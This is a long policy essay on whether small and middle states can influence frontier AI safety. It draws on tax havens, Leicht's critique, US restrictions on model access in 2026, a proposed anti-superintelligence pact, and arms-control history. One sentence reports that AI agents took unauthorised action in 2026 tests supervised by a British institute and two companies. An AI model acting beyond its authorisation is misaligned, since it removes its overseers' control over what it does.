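Later pressure on tax havens worked. In 2010 the United States passed a law that puts a 30 percent tax on many American payments to foreign banks that do not report their American customers. Most havens now cooperate, because their banks could not do without the American market. Data centres depend on American chips in a similar way, so the United States starts with the kind of leverage over AI hosts that the OECD lacked over tax havens.

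### Unwilling and unable

A government may let illicit customers through because it wants their money or because it cannot find them. Tax-haven research suggests that these two reasons usually apply to different governments. Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens*, estimate that a typical country with under a million people has a 26 percent chance of being a haven if it is badly governed and a 61 percent chance if it is well governed. A 2006 draft of the study, with slightly different figures, compares Brazil's quality of government with Portugal's. People who hide money from their own tax office still want honest courts and a stable state to protect it.

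AI companies looking for lax rules would presumably want a well-governed state with reliable electricity. If so, the states most able to attract them with lax rules are rich and competent ones, such as Singapore, Ireland or the United Arab Emirates. Good government isn't evidence that a state is doing this, but a well-governed state can't easily claim that it lacked the staff to check on the companies.

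Smallpox eradication shows how to deal with states that are unable to do their part. Barrett judges that nearly every country had enough reason to help eradicate the disease, but some poor ones lacked the means. Foreign donors gave about 100 million dollars over about ten years, while the poor countries paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease at home. The world has saved an estimated 1.35 billion dollars a year since. Sanctions would not have helped Somalia find the last patient. For chips, the equivalent would be money and training for customs officers, or a shared register of suspect buyers.

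An unwilling state needs a reason to change its mind. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, eventually offered developing countries payment for the extra costs of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In AI, the obvious offer is guaranteed access to chips or frontier models in return for safety commitments. Participants in the Stanford workshop discussed such a bargain and saw three main obstacles. Other governments do not trust American promises to last, and it is unclear what a state could bargain with if it has nothing the United States wants. Safety commitments, especially those on catastrophic risks, also have little appeal in many countries that put development and the economy first.

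Penalties could fall on states that took proper care, and Varian's paper contains a rule for avoiding this. When the weakest effort decides the outcome, making a party pay for every failure does not generally produce the right level of care. It works better to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. Under this rule, a country that ran the agreed checks on chip shipments would owe nothing if an illicit one still got through. Poor countries must be able to afford to meet the standard, or others must pay for it.

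An outside government can test whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce AI safety rules. It can name a suspect company and see whether anyone investigates, or pay for more inspectors and see whether they are allowed to inspect. Counting leaks is not enough to tell the difference. A state that passes a law to keep data-centre customers secret has shown that it is unwilling.

### What the argument would have to show

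The US government worries most about leaks of chips and compute, which have a precedent in the nuclear-smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had parts made in Malaysia. Leaked chips support the weak-link claim only if they sped up a dangerous project by a meaningful amount of time. One test is what happens when the country they leaked through tightens its rules. If prices jump or projects stall, that country was the weak link. If the traffic moves to a neighboring country at the same price, it was one of many openings, and closing it alone achieves little.

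A sovereign model weakens safety elsewhere if it is open-weight and lets people do harm that they could not do with models already available. This is hard for a small country's model to do, because it would have to outperform the free models from Chinese and American companies at something dangerous. A model that only has weaker safeguards may still cause trouble at home, but it adds little risk abroad, since a criminal can download a better model and remove its safeguards.

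Lax law is the hardest channel to find direct evidence for, because it can weaken safety rules elsewhere without any developer moving. If a developer does relocate, one would need to show that it moved to escape safety rules and not for lower taxes or cheap power. Other governments might also water down their own laws because a developer threatened to leave. Proving that would require ministers or officials who admit to it, or draft laws that got weaker after a company named a rival location.

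### Large states as the weaker link

Critics of the weak-link view object that large states are often the worse offenders, and the history of tax havens offers many examples. Palan (2002), in *Tax havens and the commercialisation of state sovereignty*, traces easy company registration to New Jersey in the 1880s, where a New York corporate lawyer persuaded the governor to raise money that way. Delaware soon followed. In 1929, British judges ruled that a company could register in London without paying British tax if it did no business in the country. In 1957, the Bank of England let London's banks deal in foreign currency outside its rules. Small havens later copied these practices, and Palan adds that most havens are merely booking centres for London, Tokyo and New York.

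Disease control provides a similar case. In 2003 China hid the outbreak of SARS, a new and deadly lung infection, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had no legal obligation to report it. No small state's negligence did comparable damage in that episode.

Critics point out that the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and that the agents that took unauthorised action in the 2026 tests did so under the supervision of a British government institute and two leading companies. If the danger is a reckless developer, that developer is most likely to be in the United States or China. The weakest-effort formula then undermines the argument it is used to support, because strengthening any link except the weakest changes nothing. Stricter laws in Thailand or Estonia would not improve safety until the United States and China had stricter laws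 too.

The objection is weaker for chips, since the United States does try to control them and the gaps are mostly abroad. Even for developers, the weakest links could change. If the United States and China agreed on limits, companies that wanted to escape them would look for another country to host them, and Scher and colleagues expect the rest of the world to need only a couple of years to catch up. Small states' laws would then matter a great deal, and it would be late to start writing them.

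## The case that small states matter little to frontier AI

Anton Leicht thinks that hardly any government outside the United States and China can change how dangerous the most capable AI models become. His early 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges AI safety advocates to stop treating middle powers as a way to influence American and Chinese developers. People who hope that small states will set standards and people who fear that they will leave gaps both assume that these states can affect how dangerous the models become.

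### An old doubt

In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), a review of the first wave of books on small states, the political scientist Robert Keohane classified states by how much their leaders think they can influence the international system, rather than by population. Leaders of a great power think it can do so alone, perhaps decisively, and leaders of a secondary power think it can have some effect alone. Leaders of a middle power think it needs a small group or an international institution. Leaders of a small state think it cannot make a significant difference even in a small group. By this definition, Canada differs from Iceland because its leaders think joining a small coalition would help, and nearly every plan for weaker states in AI involves a coalition.

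Keohane thought small states were worth studying, remarking that Lilliputians who can tie up Gulliver deserve as careful a study as the giant (Long 2017, *It's not the size, it's the relationship*). Realists are more pessimistic, and exactly two powers dominate frontier AI, which is the situation their argument addresses. They argue that when two powers dominate the world, a small state's support means little to either, and it gains little by changing sides (Long 2017, *Small states, great power?*).

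Small states can sometimes prevail when they have something a great power needs. Iceland, with some 220,000 people, won a fishing dispute with Britain in 1976 after threatening to close a NATO base that the United States used to track Soviet submarines. Most small states have nothing comparable in AI.

### Why Leicht thinks outside pressure fails

Leicht starts with the "Brussels effect", a mechanism that has worked. If a large market sets conditions for selling a product, and a separate version for that market would cost too much, the manufacturer changes the product everywhere. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In the same way, a rule about selling AI in Europe ends up governing how companies in California train it.

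Leicht thinks regulating foreign technology companies works best the first time. Mid-level officials agree on a text, companies build compliance departments around it, and by the time senior politicians notice, the law is hard to undo. AI laws no longer go unnoticed like this, because governments now treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, and the US administration watches for foreign laws that bind American technology companies. His main example is the EU AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He considers its safety code for the most capable models well made, but he expects any developer that found a duty too burdensome to ask the White House for help. He doubts that a Democratic president would be much keener on European regulation.

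He is harsher about the United Nations. He suspects most people with real power over AI have never heard of the campaign there for "red lines", a list of things AI must never do.

Companies lobbied hard against the GDPR and members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, so it is an odd example of a law that passed unnoticed. Public attention alone evidently doesn't stop such laws. The bigger change is that the United States is now willing to retaliate, and Leicht's argument depends mostly on that.

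Leicht also claims that such efforts do harm. American opponents of AI regulation can call it European or internationalist, a charge he says safety advocates in the United States often have to defend themselves against. Advocates abroad look indifferent to their own country because they ask its government to spend scarce influence on a benefit for the whole world. He complains that many were reluctant to support European data centres and models because they feared adding another competitor to the AI race.

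He offers little evidence for this part, citing no vote or poll showing that American politicians rejected a safety measure because of what advocates did in Brussels. This administration would probably dislike European technology law anyway. He also concedes that the most damaging perception, of a movement that regulates Americans behind voters' backs, has not yet spread.

### Defence and imports

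Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for what models do after release. He expects criminals to see people in rich middle powers as good targets for blackmail and terrorism. The United States might restrict the models if it were worried. The EU cannot, so it would have to pay for defences, which other countries could then use. He is equally concerned about income. If American AI companies take over work that Spaniards do now, the United States can tax the profits and redistribute them, while Spain has few ways to respond. He also fears that a cornered country with a key position in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development, with ruinous consequences for itself.

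To keep up, these countries should buy frontier AI and not try to build it, as Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argued in the spring of 2026. The most ambitious national projects aim to reach the computing capacity that America had a year earlier. Buyers face three levels of risk:

- The supplier raises prices or withholds its best version. A country can protect itself by making sure that it can switch models.
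- The supplier rations access when computing power runs short. It helps to buy from several suppliers in different places and to own some data centres.
- The supplier cuts the country off. Secure computers for the most sensitive uses would soften the blow, as would a second-best model from a close ally, such as France's Mistral.

Leicht treated a complete cut-off as a distant possibility because it would wreck the exporter's credibility for a long time. One came within months, though it was short and also affected American users.

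### Access in the summer of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of frontier models before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

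Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and said that the government had requested the limited release. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Two papers from opposite sides of American politics agree that the voluntary programme had become a system of prior approval: the left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's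 *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in the *Lawfare* article *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The 19-day loss of access to Fable 5 is strong evidence that Washington decides who may use the best American models. A ministry in Tallinn or Wellington that had built a service on the model would have had nobody to appeal to. The episode is weaker evidence that safety advocates are wasting their time, because the US government held back three frontier models within a month over security fears. But it acted for its own reasons, which supports Leicht's advice that anyone who wants to influence American developers should work in the United States.

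### A pact against superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, also start from the weakness of small states, but conclude that weaker states should join forces to stop anyone, superpowers included, from building superintelligence. The earlier paper behind their plan, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that access to AI will determine almost everything in world politics, and that the leader's advantage will only grow once AI does most AI research. Weaker states would then face what the two groups call the "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it has won. They would also share the risk of extinction if the winner lost control of its AI.

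Their plan works as follows:

1. Governments sign a binding treaty, but it takes effect only when the members have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Until then, nobody pays much or provokes a superpower.
2. Members accept limits on AI research and a system for verifying them. The rules could come from the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, although that draft relies on American and Chinese leadership.
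3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.
4. If an outsider crosses an agreed line in its research, all members impose the agreed penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

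The groups hope that each new member will increase the disadvantage of staying outside. Eventually each superpower would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone. The groups admit that the plan depends on speed, because a superpower that thinks it is close to total victory may accept any temporary loss.

A coalition could reach 20 percent of world GDP without either superpower. Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* describes a proposed coalition with around 30 percent. Reaching a fifth of the world's population is harder. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have less than a tenth, so they would need India, or else all of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Attendees at the Stanford workshop heard that governments in many such countries see rogue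 AI as a remote danger.

Small states barely count towards either threshold. By UN estimates, countries with fewer than 10 million people have about 300 million people between them, less than 4 percent of humanity. They could win a vote in the General Assembly, but the pact could take effect without any of them.

### The reward for leaving

Leicht calls the pact "admirably honest" because it shows what it would take for weaker states to control frontier AI. But he thinks it is impossible to sell, because it offers no way to back down, its members would have very different politics, and each would gain a great deal by defecting. A country that left would get American AI back, and Washington would presumably offer something extra.

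A simple calculation shows who would be most tempted. A member does better by staying if

d × V > c

where d is how much its departure would lower the pact's chance of success, V is what success is worth to it, and c is the cost of staying, including the offers it turns down. Suppose every country values success at 50 years of national income, and staying costs 5 percent of income a year. If Germany's departure would lower the chance of success by five percentage points, staying is worth two and a half years of income to Germany, enough to justify 50 years of costs. If the departure of a country of five million would lower it by a tenth of a point, staying is worth a twentieth of a year's income, and one year of costs uses that up. The numbers are invented, but the gap does not depend on how rich the two countries are. Economic pressure adds up across members, so each small member can tell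 itself that the others will manage without it.

The pact's supporters reply that a defector would lose its trade with the members, but this would deter only a country that trades more with them than with the United States. They also argue that no government should give up national survival for any benefit, however large. That would persuade a government that believed its survival was at stake, but Leicht notes that nobody has made much progress in convincing smaller governments that it is.

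The American government would also try to split a coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft treats membership in Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It seems to have been aimed at a new Chinese-led organisation, but it doesn't mention China, so it could also cover a pact among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

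Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, though he has an interest in their believing this. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, wants them to cooperate more but expects their differing interests to limit solidarity. Patrick's best evidence that they can resist pressure is the G20 summit of November 2025, where the other members issued a declaration although Trump had pressed them not to. However, issuing a declaration is much easier than joining an embargo on American AI, which would seriously harm the countries taking part.

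Even some Canadian supporters of AI regulation doubt that their country has much influence alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an adviser said "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser proposed building a coalition first. Another speaker said that many employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust their own government to do so in good faith.

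Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers use the same leverage to secure access to AI. They would keep supplying chips and equipment to the United States as long as it shared its best models, and would threaten to sell to China if it stopped. The author admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Few small states have chips or chipmaking equipment to withhold. Forethought also suggests buying large stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. This might suit Norway, whose state fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, but Norway would have to negotiate the guarantee because ordinary shareholders don't get one.

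### Pooling information and purchases

Two think tanks, Chatham House in London and Brookings in Washington, propose less ambitious coalitions. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) begins with who could use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release publicly in April because it considered it too good at finding security holes. Twelve partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations received it to secure their own systems. The UK AI Security Institute also got access, and the EU received an offer after talks, but most other governments got neither. This also complicates Leicht's alternative, because a country that wants to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would want to use the model to find their security holes.

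Chatham House recommends that middle powers use the existing network of government AI bodies, which includes Britain, Japan and Kenya, to share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. They should also bargain with AI companies as a bloc. The companies share some of their interests, since they want customers to trust them and want to avoid a system-wide crash. Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for use in an AI-related cyber crisis, especially if talks between the United States and China stall.

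The think tank draws partly on the 2017 attacks, in which malicious software disrupted English hospitals and more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. Sharing information helps in such a case because the person with the answer could be in any country. It is also much easier to sustain than an embargo, because a member that leaves stops receiving warnings and gains little in return.

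Brookings proposes a more expensive plan, mainly for Europe, Japan and South Korea. They would share large training runs, computing power and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. Governments would also promise to buy the results. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, compared with at most 10 billion euros of public money for the EU's planned AI data centres, so purchasing could do far more than subsidies. Members that stopped contributing would lose cheap computing power and access to each other's public contracts, which would give them a reason to stay that the pact against superintelligence lacks, since leaving that pact would free a country from a burden.

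The Brookings plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions. It would not end American control either, since Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as the starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The plan aims to preserve choice for its members and would do little about loss of control over AI in an American or Chinese laboratory.

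### A state of five million

Leicht's point that middle powers cannot build frontier models holds for Norway at least as well as for Germany. But his account of foreign regulation needs adjusting for small states, because it assumes a market that companies are unwilling to lose. The EU has about 450 million people, while a developer could leave a market of five million at little loss. However, Ireland, Finland and Estonia vote on EU law, and Norway has to adopt much of it without a vote. For a small European state, EU membership therefore matters more than population, but New Zealand and Singapore belong to no comparable bloc.

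The claim that trying to influence AI governance discredits safety work seems much weaker for small states. American politicians are unlikely to campaign against Icelandic ideas of governance, so Iceland can propose things that would cause a quarrel if they came from the EU. But its proposals may go unopposed because nobody in Washington has read them. Leicht's worry about limited talent applies more strongly to small states, because the few officials who understand AI would have to both draft the treaty and prepare hospitals for AI.

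The more modest strategies depend as much on money and expertise as on size. A longer Chatham House paper on national AI strategy lists four. A country can specialise, as the Netherlands does in chipmaking machines, or align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. It can share resources with its neighbours, and the paper suggests that Nordic countries could coordinate on data centres. Or it can hedge by combining suppliers, which takes technical skill like that of Singapore or Japan. Brookings names the Nordic countries as possible later members and would give access in proportion to contributions, so Burundi, with little to contribute, would receive little.

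Switzerland and Singapore are better placed to host a private channel between rivals than Germany or Canada, which both belong to NATO. Hosting requires discretion and the trust of both sides, which don't depend on the size of a country's AI industry. But the channel would carry only what Washington and Beijing chose to tell each other.

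## What small states achieved in arms control

No government has joined a pact against superintelligence, so we can only guess how well one would hold together. But small states have been trying to restrain the great powers' weapons since the 1950s, and most of those attempts have run long enough to judge.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, feared that many more countries would get them and that each new owner would make nuclear war more likely. That October he asked the UN General Assembly to recognise the danger. The United States was arranging to station nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and few of them wanted a debate. The key paragraph of his draft resolution received 37 votes in favour and none against, but 44 countries abstained, so Aiken withdrew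 the draft.

Aiken proposed a new text every year. In 1959, 68 countries voted for it and the Soviet bloc abstained. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted in favour and the United States abstained, because the resolution asked nuclear states not to hand their weapons to others and Washington was considering a shared NATO nuclear force. The 1961 version asked nuclear states not to give up "control" of their weapons. American bombs could therefore stay in West Germany as long as Americans decided on their use, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote.

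The superpowers needed almost seven more years to agree on a treaty. In the early 1960s the United States planned a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign any treaty that allowed West Germans a part in the fleet. China tested its first bomb in 1964, the United States gradually dropped the fleet, and in August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and Ireland signed first. Its opening articles divide the duties much as Aiken had. Nuclear states may not pass the weapons on, and other members may not build or accept them.

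About 190 states now belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, since American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

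Aiken found wording that both superpowers could accept and kept the subject under discussion while they quarrelled, but he could not end the quarrel. If Washington had insisted on its fleet, his unanimous resolution would probably not have led to a treaty. Ireland's success therefore fits the marginal-player view better than its reputation suggests, although without Ireland the superpowers might have taken longer or agreed on something looser.

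### Three bans without the great powers

The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons went ahead even though the main military powers refused to join. Two of them began after negotiations failed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

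An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it, whether a soldier during the war or a farmer twenty years later. In May 1996 the states party to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada, a mid-sized power, then invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text, Belgium and Norway hosted talks, and a network of charities publicized the effort. The negotiators in Oslo could outvote an objector. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and left when the others refused. More than 120 states signed the ban that December.

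A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. After members of the CCW declined to negotiate a ban in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo and repeated the Canadian method. At the final round in Ireland in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty. Britain agreed to give up its remaining cluster munitions in the last days of the talks. In return, the treaty allows members to fight alongside allies who still use these weapons, which let most of NATO join.

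Campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons worked through the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and Costa Rica's ambassador, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired the treaty negotiations. The United States urged its allies to oppose the talks, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. In 2020 the United States asked countries that had joined the treaty to withdraw.

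| Treaty | Members (approximate) | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 161, after five withdrawals | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | 110 | The same five, and Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |

The landmine ban did the most to change behaviour. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. About 50 countries once made them. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly survey, now lists about a dozen producers or possible producers. It estimates that stocks in states outside the treaty fell from about 160 million in 1999 to about 50 million. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but exceeded 6,000 in 2024, largely because of the wars in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

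The treaty's effect on the United States is harder to judge. American forces last used mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress stopped exports in 1992. The treaty came five years too late to influence that decision, although the campaign for a ban may have done so. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia had been laying them in large numbers.

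The cluster munitions ban shows a similar split between members and non-members. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons containing about 179 million small bombs. Among non-members, Syria used cluster munitions heavily from 2012, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, over the objections of some allies. The best sign that the norm influences non-members came in December 2016, when the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, after months of questions from the press and the British parliament, admitted dropping British-made cluster bombs and promised to stop using that type.

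There is little sign that the nuclear ban has had any such effect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, some 2,700 fewer than when states adopted the ban. But the number fell because the United States and Russia were dismantling old warheads, which they had begun doing long before the ban. China's arsenal more than doubled in the same period, to about 600.

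Most armies could manage without landmines, and cluster munitions were useful but replaceable, while no nuclear state believes it can do without its deterrent. The landmine ban also bound producers from the start, including France and Britain, whereas no member of the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons when it joined.

Singapore is interested in AI norms but belongs to none of the three treaties, and Landmine Monitor has long listed it as a producer of landmines. A small state that worries about its neighbours may want the same weapons as a large state.

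### The withdrawals of 2025

Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty. On 18 March the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also intended to withdraw. Poland has some 37 million people, but the other four countries are small.

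| State | Notice to the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The governments argued that Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so the ban constrained only one side. The parliament of Finland, which has a border of some 1,340 kilometres with Russia, voted to leave by 157 to 18. A government that expects to need mines also has to leave while it is still at peace, because withdrawal takes six months and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for.

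Norway also borders Russia, but it decided to stay in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the stigma on mines would make it easier for others to use them again. Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, so staying is easier for it, but it is the clearest case of a small state keeping the norm when it had a reason not to. Most other members have no hostile army next door, so their loyalty over the past 27 years is weak evidence of what they would do if Russia were their neighbour.

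So far, about 160 states have stayed in the mine ban and the five that left intend to use mines only in a defensive war, as the ban's supporters can point out. But officials in Finland and Lithuania said within weeks that they wanted to start making mines, and Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, in March 2025. A small state threatened by a great power outside the treaty has to weigh its moral commitment against its survival, and four of the five small members facing that choice on NATO's eastern border left.

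Finland still supported some international norms after it left the landmine treaty. Eight months later, its president published the September call for control of frontier AI. Limits on AI could run into the same problem as the treaty. A country would find it hard to keep a promise not to build weapons that choose their own targets if a neighbour attacked it with them.

### Khan's workshops in Dubai and Malaysia

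The best historical case for the weak-link view is Khan's network, which sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His main product was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. A weapons programme needs thousands of them, and most of the parts look like ordinary industrial goods. Khan had copied the designs in the Netherlands, where he worked in the early 1970s for a supplier to a European enrichment company.

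The network used Dubai as its office and warehouse. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran a computer company there and handled much of the money and shipping. Suppliers in Europe, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere sent goods to trading companies in Dubai, which prepared new papers for the goods and sent them on. To the supplier's own government, the shipment looked like an export to a friendly port. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, Tahir also arranged for used centrifuges from Pakistan to reach Iran through Dubai in the mid-1990s, for about $3 million.

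Libya had ordered some 10,000 centrifuges, and Tahir gave part of the work to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory outside Kuala Lumpur, under a contract worth about $3.4 million. The factory made 14 types of aluminium component from metal bought from the Singapore branch of a German firm, and sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya, and inspectors found the parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

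The Malaysian police concluded that the factory's managers believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The police had a reason to be lenient, because the prime minister's son was a large shareholder in the parent company, but their account is plausible. A Swiss engineer whom Tahir had placed in the factory supervised the work and took the drawings with him when he left. No published evidence shows that the Malaysian government knew what the parts were for. Malaysia then had no general law controlling the export of such parts, so customs officers would have had no rule to enforce.

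Dubai's position is worse. No published evidence shows that its rulers knew about Khan's business either, but they knew that smugglers liked the port. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control reported in 2004 that Dubai officials had let 66 high-speed switches, which can trigger a nuclear weapon, go on to Pakistan in 2003 despite American protests. Dubai's economy was based on trade in goods bound for other countries, and checking every box would have slowed that trade.

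Larger countries had better information about the Khan network and also let it continue. American and British intelligence had penetrated it by about 2000 and watched it for about three years to learn more. Pakistan, where the technology came from, pardoned Khan a day after he confessed on television in February 2004. How much its army had known is still in dispute. Shutting down the network's operations in Dubai would have hurt it badly, but someone in Islamabad first had to let the technology out of the laboratories.

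The UN Security Council, which then included Pakistan, responded on 28 April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their missiles and related materials from terrorists and other private actors. The laws must cover exports, goods in transit, brokers and finance, which were the gaps Khan had used. Some small states disliked having fifteen governments write law for everyone. The resolution also created a committee to collect reports and match countries that need help with countries willing to give it.

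More than 180 states have since submitted at least one report. Singapore had already passed an export-control law in 2002, before the network came to light. The United Arab Emirates passed one in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act, which also covers transit and brokers, in 2010. Malaysia now uses that act to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

Passing laws took three to six years, and enforcement has been patchy. In 2017, seven years after Malaysia passed its export control act, UN investigators described Glocom, a company that sold North Korean military radios and presented itself as Malaysian. No nuclear smuggling network as large as Khan's has come to light since 2004. The new laws may have prevented one, or later smugglers may have avoided detection. Resolution 1540 at least gave other governments a legal obligation to cite when they asked a host state to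 investigate.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person giving the final order. Small states have sought rules for these weapons in the same forums they used for mines and nuclear weapons, often with the same countries in the lead. Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on them in 2023, which the disarmament committee approved by 164 votes to 5 (Computer Weekly, 2023). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* records 152 votes in favour in the full Assembly that year and 166 for a resolution in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6.

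*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) lists 31 sponsors of the resolution, 18 of which have fewer than 10 million people, among them Kiribati, Tonga, Malta and San Marino. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, thought the text too modest because it only asked the CCW to finish its preparations "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 text called on the CCW to move to negotiations. The committee backed it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against it with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

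The Netherlands tried a softer approach with a series of meetings called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which produced only non-binding texts. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first meeting in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed plan, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

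Dutch diplomats did better in Geneva, where they chaired the CCW's group of experts on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 all 128 CCW members agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. At the start of one session that year, WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, counted more than 40 states ready to negotiate a treaty. By the end it counted more than 70, after a group of African states joined them.

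Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the CCW to start treaty talks, with 25 days of negotiation and a finished draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva under a Swiss president from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the next morning. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

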